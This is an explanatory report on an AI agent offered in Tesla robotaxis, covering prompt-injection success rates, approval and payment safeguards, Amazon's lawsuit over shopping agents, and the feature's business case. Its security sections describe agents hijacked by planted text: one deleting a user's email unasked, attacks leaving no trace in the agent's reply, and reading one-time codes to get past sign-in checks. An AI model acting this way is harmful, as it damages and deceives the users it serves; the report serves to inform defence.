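Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the first figures on how often attacks against a browser agent succeed in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). It ran 123 tests covering 29 kinds of attack, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. In one test, an email posing as a security notice caused the unprotected agent to delete the user's messages without asking. Three months later, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better protections, against an attacker that adapted its methods. Anthropic still called that a meaningful risk.

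*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition that tested a wider range of models. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models that were using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 8,600 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to its user. A passenger who only hears "Done" similarly has no way of noticing what else the agent did.

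The company's own *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in email, banking, travel and workplace chat with attacks planted in them. That is a good result, but AgentDojo's attacks are well known and don't adapt to the model as a determined attacker would. Grok 4 is also several versions older than the models behind Grok Bot, some of which come from other companies. There doesn't seem to be a published rate for Grok Bot itself.

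These figures measure how often an attack works once the agent has encountered it, not the chance that something goes wrong during a ride, since most emails and shop pages contain no attack. But an attacker can easily try many times. Even at a 0.5% success rate, someone who sent 200 different messages would expect about one to work, if each had the same chance as an average attempt in the competition.

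### Do the approval steps protect a passenger?

SpaceXSI's main defense is Auto Review, which is on by default. SpaceXSI instructs it to count only the user's own messages as requests, so text in an email or on a web page should never authorize anything. This is the right rule for prompt injection, but a model has to apply it, and SpaceXSI doesn't publish the model's error rate. The company advises users to treat Auto Review as an addition to limited permissions, not a replacement. It also lists things Auto Review doesn't check, including what the agent writes to its memory. An instruction that got into the memory could in principle affect later jobs.

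Cursor warns that approvals and automated review are "aids only" and may miss harmful actions. The warning is partly legal caution. VelvetShark agreed with every stop Auto Review made, which is encouraging, but none of those jobs involved a deliberate attack by an outsider.

An approval step works only if the person understands what they are approving. At a desk, the user sees a card that shows the proposed action and its details, sometimes with a warning that it can't be undone. SpaceXSI tells users to check the target and the values, and not to approve anything they can't identify. A passenger who hears only "Shall I send it?" can't make those checks. To match the card, a spoken request would have to name the recipient and read out the message, or give the shop, the item, the address and the total. A passenger can probably open the card on a phone instead, but would then lose the hands-free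 convenience that Tesla is offering.

People also get tired of approving things, so someone at home might reasonably choose "Always allow" for email replies, which saves a rule to their account. SpaceXSI doesn't specify whether that rule also applies in a robotaxi. If it does, a companion's joke could be sent as a reply without the account holder's approval.

Limited permissions are more dependable because they don't rely on anyone's judgment at the time. An agent with no access to a mailbox can't leak its contents, however clever the attack. But the agent needs broad access to run the errands that make it attractive, and permissions can combine in ways users may not expect. SpaceXSI notes that when a website emails a one-time code to check who is signing in, the agent can read the code from a connected Gmail account. This saves the user a step, but it also means that an agent under an attacker's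 influence could get past a check that many websites rely on.

Payments are the easiest thing to protect because another company can ask the customer to confirm them. Grok Bot works with Link, Stripe's payment wallet, which lets customers approve either each purchase or an overall budget and creates a new virtual card number every time. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent receives the card only after the customer has approved the request in Link's app or website, and the card can be restricted to one shop and one amount. A hijacked agent could therefore request a payment but not approve it. MoonPay's *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026) describes a similar option for the Grok chatbot, PayBox, in which the user confirms each transaction with a passkey before money moves.

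A card saved in Grok Bot's own vault is less secure. SpaceXSI's security page of 12 November says that the model never sees a saved card. Its page on approvals, updated eleven days later, says that in the Grok Bot app the agent can see the card's number and security code so that it can type them at checkout. The later page is more specific and probably correct.

Users who add someone else's Bot from a shared link give its instructions access to their connected accounts. SpaceXSI's *Third-party bot terms* (2026) state that the company doesn't verify that such Bots are safe.

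If a passenger leaves no card in the vault, approves each purchase in Link and makes the agent ask before sending email, a mistaken order is likely to be a nuisance at worst. These precautions protect privacy much less, because the agent can read a mailbox without spending or sending anything, and the approval steps mostly apply to what it does next.

### Does Amazon allow it?

Adding a product to an Amazon cart, the only task anyone has shown in a robotaxi, may also need Amazon's consent. Amazon says outside shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to admit them. On 4 November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that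 an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary order barring Perplexity's Comet agent from customers' password-protected accounts. She reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Later that month the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed, so Comet could keep using the accounts for the time being.

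If Chesney's distinction stands, SpaceXSI would need Amazon's agreement as well as the passenger's spoken request for the cart feature to be lawful. Neither company seems to have announced such an agreement. Tribuna attributes all the tasks it lists, including the cart, to connectors. A connector built with Amazon's cooperation would solve the problem, but Tribuna doesn't name one, and it may have used "connector" loosely to mean any link to an outside account.

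If the agent uses Amazon's website instead, Amazon may be able to block it without going to court. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, so its traffic comes from an ordinary home connection. Grok Bot normally browses from a data center, and SpaceXSI acknowledges that all its users share a fixed set of internet addresses, which some websites already block. If Amazon blocked them too, the feature would stop working in every robotaxi at once. Few taxi passengers will have set up a home computer to carry the agent's traffic, as VelvetShark did.

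If Amazon objected, it could act against the passenger's account as well as against SpaceXSI, because Cursor makes customers responsible for complying with the terms of any service they connect. This risk is lower with shops that have chosen to work with agents. Gopuff built its shopping assistant on Grok, and Grok Bot can pay at stores that run on Shopify through Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet. Merritt's cart shows that Amazon's website or systems let the agent in on one weekend in October, but not that Amazon had agreed to it.

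## Whether an agent in the cabin improves the ride

Tesla's published case for the agent is short. According to Wilson, Yun-Ta Tsai described it as a way to set the service apart from conventional ride-hailing, and the company says it will change how passengers use their travel time. Tribuna's headline similarly calls the cars portable offices and shops. Wilson adds that Tesla presents the agent as the main advantage of its service, but neither Tsai nor the Robotaxi account claimed that in their launch posts.

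Nobody at Tesla seems to have argued the case in full. To get from "passengers can talk to an agent" to "people will choose a Tesla", the company needs roughly five premises:

1. Passengers have attention to spare during the ride.
2. Speaking to the car is better than using a phone.
3. The tasks fit into a short ride.
4. Rival services lack the feature.
5. The feature affects which service people book.

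Tesla and its supporters don't appear to have answered objections to any of these in print. Unless someone is named, the replies below are ones they could make.

### Time to spare

A Cybercab passenger doesn't have to drive or supervise the car, so the premise about attention is the least doubtful of the five. But passengers in an ordinary taxi or an Uber have the same free time, so it is an advantage of robotaxis only over driving oneself.

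Tesla could reply that a cabin with no driver is different, since few people would dictate an email about their salary within earshot of a stranger. That privacy is a real advantage for a passenger riding alone, although the agent creates privacy problems of its own. Any other driverless car, including Waymo's, has the same advantage.

The agent also has to compete for the passenger's attention. According to Axios, a promotional video at the Cybercab's launch advertised theater, music and gaming apps on a 22-inch touchscreen. Some passengers will want to rest instead. For a simple errand, the agent may need only a few seconds of instruction and can then work while the passenger watches a film, but a task that needs several approvals would demand more attention.

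### The phone in the passenger's hand

According to Tribuna, the main convenience is that riders can shop, write emails and order coffee without handling a phone. But a subscriber can use a phone to give the same Bot the same jobs while riding in a Tesla, a Waymo or a bus.

Other companies also offer agents on phones. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't measure regular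 use, but a robotaxi customer may well arrive with an agent that already has their preferences, possibly one other than Grok Bot.

A Robotaxi customer needs a phone for the ride anyway, and the phone is better for some of the agent's work, such as checking the details of an approval.

The car would be a better place to use an agent than the phone only if it offered something the phone lacks, and a few things might qualify.

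| What the car has | What an agent could do with it | Is Grok Bot known to use it in a robotaxi? |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and speakers | Take a request while the phone stays in a pocket | Yes, according to Tribuna's account of Merritt's trial |
| Large touchscreen | Show a cart, a draft email or a choice of restaurants | No report of it |
| Route and destination | Pick a shop near the drop-off point | No report of it |
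| Expected arrival time | Have a coffee ready, or tell a friend when to come outside | No report of it |

The route and arrival time are the most promising information for an agent in the cabin to use. If a passenger going to a friend's apartment asked for flowers, the agent could choose a florist two blocks from the destination, check that it would still be open, and order a bouquet to be ready when the car arrived. Without that information, it would have to ask for the address and time, which the passenger could just as easily type into a phone.

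The Starbucks order in an owner's car came close to this. Tesla could do something similar in robotaxis because it already has the trip data. But a phone agent could get much the same information from the phone's location and a sentence from its user, so even here an agent in the car would mostly save the passenger some explaining.

Speech may also suit people who get carsick when they look down at a screen, or who can't easily use one. Nobody seems to have made this argument for Grok Bot in print. It is a good reason to offer voice control, but a phone can provide that too. For now, the agent would probably add only the small convenience of not having to take out a phone.

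### A ride of about four miles

Tesla doesn't appear to publish the average length of its rides, but Waymo's California figures give some idea of a typical robotaxi trip. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that rides there averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.93 in the second. A 4.25-mile ride takes 17 minutes at 15 miles an hour and about ten minutes at 25.

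A ten-minute ride is long enough to add a cleaning product to a cart or dictate a short email, but it may not be enough to choose a dinner within a budget if the agent has to compare menus and ask the rider questions. Some of the tasks that would best demonstrate what an agent can do are also the least likely to finish before the car arrives.

Grok Bot may take on longer jobs under Musk's plans. On 31 August he wrote that it would also find and negotiate the best deal for its users. Basenor reported the promise but gave no release date. Comparing prices might take a few minutes, but negotiating could take hours because the agent would have to wait for the seller to answer.

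The length of the ride will matter much less if Tesla confirms that a job keeps running after the passenger signs out of the car, because the passenger will only need time to describe the job. But this would also weaken the case for having the agent in the car. If an agent can work unattended for an hour, the passenger could start the job from the kitchen before the taxi comes, and the ride would be just one of many convenient times to give an instruction.

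### Assistants in rival robotaxis

Waymo has the most developed alternative. In late 2025, people who examined the code of its app found that Waymo was testing an assistant based on Google's Gemini, along with the instructions it had written for the model. Electrek (2026) reported on 29 July that the assistant was launching in beta. The assistant is for the Ojai, a van Waymo designed for ride-hailing. Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026) reported that Waymo opened the Ojai to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 19 August. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced the assistant's arrival the same day.

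A rider starts Waymo's assistant by pressing an icon on the screen, and can then ask it to set the air conditioning to 65 degrees, find a coffee shop or give the history of a monument outside. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), it can also give information about the journey and Waymo. The assistant stays inactive until the rider turns it on, which both Waymo and Electrek connect with privacy.

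Waymo has been much clearer than Tesla about the limits of its in-car agent. Riders can ask Gemini to have the car pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route, and no access to live driving data. Cybercab passengers have no documented way to ask for a stop by voice. However, Grok Bot can act in a passenger's Amazon account, and Waymo has announced nothing like that for Gemini.

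So far, Gemini in the Ojai is only a voice assistant. Waymo promises to add abilities that make rides "even more productive", which is close to Tesla's pitch, but it has given no date or list of tasks. Google already lets people use Gemini with their messages and email in Android Auto, so it would have existing work to build on.

Other companies sell the ride in different ways. In *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验*, 钟 (2026) writes that Zoox, whose car also has no steering wheel, still mainly sells the absence of a driver. The robotaxi that Uber is developing with Lucid and Nuro has six seats and luggage space, which suits families and airport trips. 钟 doesn't mention an agent in either. Amazon owns Zoox and makes Alexa+, so it could probably add a similar agent easily.

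As of early December, Tesla's rivals appear to lack an agent built into the cabin that can act in a passenger's outside accounts, so Tesla could fairly claim to be first. The lead may not last, and it is narrower than it sounds because a Waymo rider can open Grok Bot on a phone.

### How many rides this could affect

In October, Musk claimed victory over Waymo based on mileage in Austin alone. Lambert explains that Tesla reported 438,000 miles there without a safety monitor in the week ending 18 October, while Waymo averaged about 406,000 a week from April to June. This compares Tesla's best week with a Waymo average that was months old because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

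| Driverless miles | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, one week | 438,000 (week ending 18 October) | 406,000 (average, April to June) |
| All cities, one week | 558,000 (best week) | 3.90 million (average, April to June) |

Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did in its whole driverless network. Waymo's total since 2020 was 271.3 million miles. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving or testing before the service opened. Tesla is growing quickly, and the Cybercab is due to start in Miami on 10 December.

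Tesla's Austin mileage rose 30% in the week ending 18 October, the first full week after the agent's launch. Wilson reports that the Austin fleet had grown eightfold in a month, which would raise mileage with or without the agent, so the increase should not be credited to it.

Mileage is a poor measure of how many people ride. Waymo was completing about 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities at the end of July, according to 钟, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for Tesla. In California, Waymo's cars had a rider aboard for about 52% of their miles in the third quarter. If Tesla's driverless cars carried riders for the same share of their miles, and their rides were as long as Waymo's, 558,000 miles would come to about 68,000 rides a week. This estimate is rough because Tesla could easily differ on both counts, and it leaves out Tesla's supervised cars in the Bay Area.

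There are no public figures for how many Robotaxi customers have whatever subscription the agent requires in the cabin, or how many of those have signed it in to a shop or an email account. If one ride in a hundred had a passenger who had done both, that would be around 700 rides a week, and one in ten would be nearly 7,000. Nothing published helps to choose between those estimates, and some passengers who could use the agent may not want to.

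### What riders choose

The last premise matters most to Tesla's business and has the least evidence. No published survey appears to measure whether robotaxi riders want an agent in the cabin, or how much they value one compared with a lower fare or a shorter wait.

The limited evidence suggests that riders have more basic concerns. The Star's *Musk launch steering-wheel-free taxi service, bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) described the Cybercab's launch as a bet that Americans would overcome their fear of riding with no control. An agent that shops does not address that fear, except perhaps by distracting riders from it. A voice that could explain why the car had stopped in the middle of a block would help more. Similarly, 钟 writes of Waymo's new screens that passengers without a driver need to know where to look, whom to ask and whether the car has understood them.

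Waymo's California figures suggest that the journey itself matters too. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and began to bring them back at the end of July. By Hubbard's calculation, weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to around 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. That pattern would fit riders avoiding a taxi that takes slower routes. It is weak evidence, though, because summer demand could also have been low and freeway access returned only gradually. September was also the first full month in which every Waymo rider in San Francisco and Los Angeles could get an Ojai with Gemini, so the assistant could explain some of the rise.

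If riders do care about speed, slow trips are a more urgent problem for Tesla than the lack of an agent. The Austin passenger who spent over an hour on a short trip would presumably have preferred to take the highway.

钟 takes a view more favorable to Tesla's strategy, arguing that competition between robotaxis is moving from whether the car can drive to whether it is pleasant to sit in. But 钟 is writing about Waymo, and thinks Waymo's size lets it put engineering effort into comfort. Tesla's service is much smaller and at an earlier stage.

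Tesla's best reply is probably that the agent may have cost it little to add, because SpaceXAI and Cursor had already built it for other customers. A cheap feature doesn't have to win many riders to be worth including. It could appeal most to people who already pay for Grok Bot and use it in their own Tesla, since a robotaxi would feel familiar when they travel without their car.

Tesla could test whether the agent affects bookings by offering it to a randomly chosen half of eligible customers and comparing how often each half rides again over the next few months. It has not published such a comparison or any figures on how often passengers use the agent.
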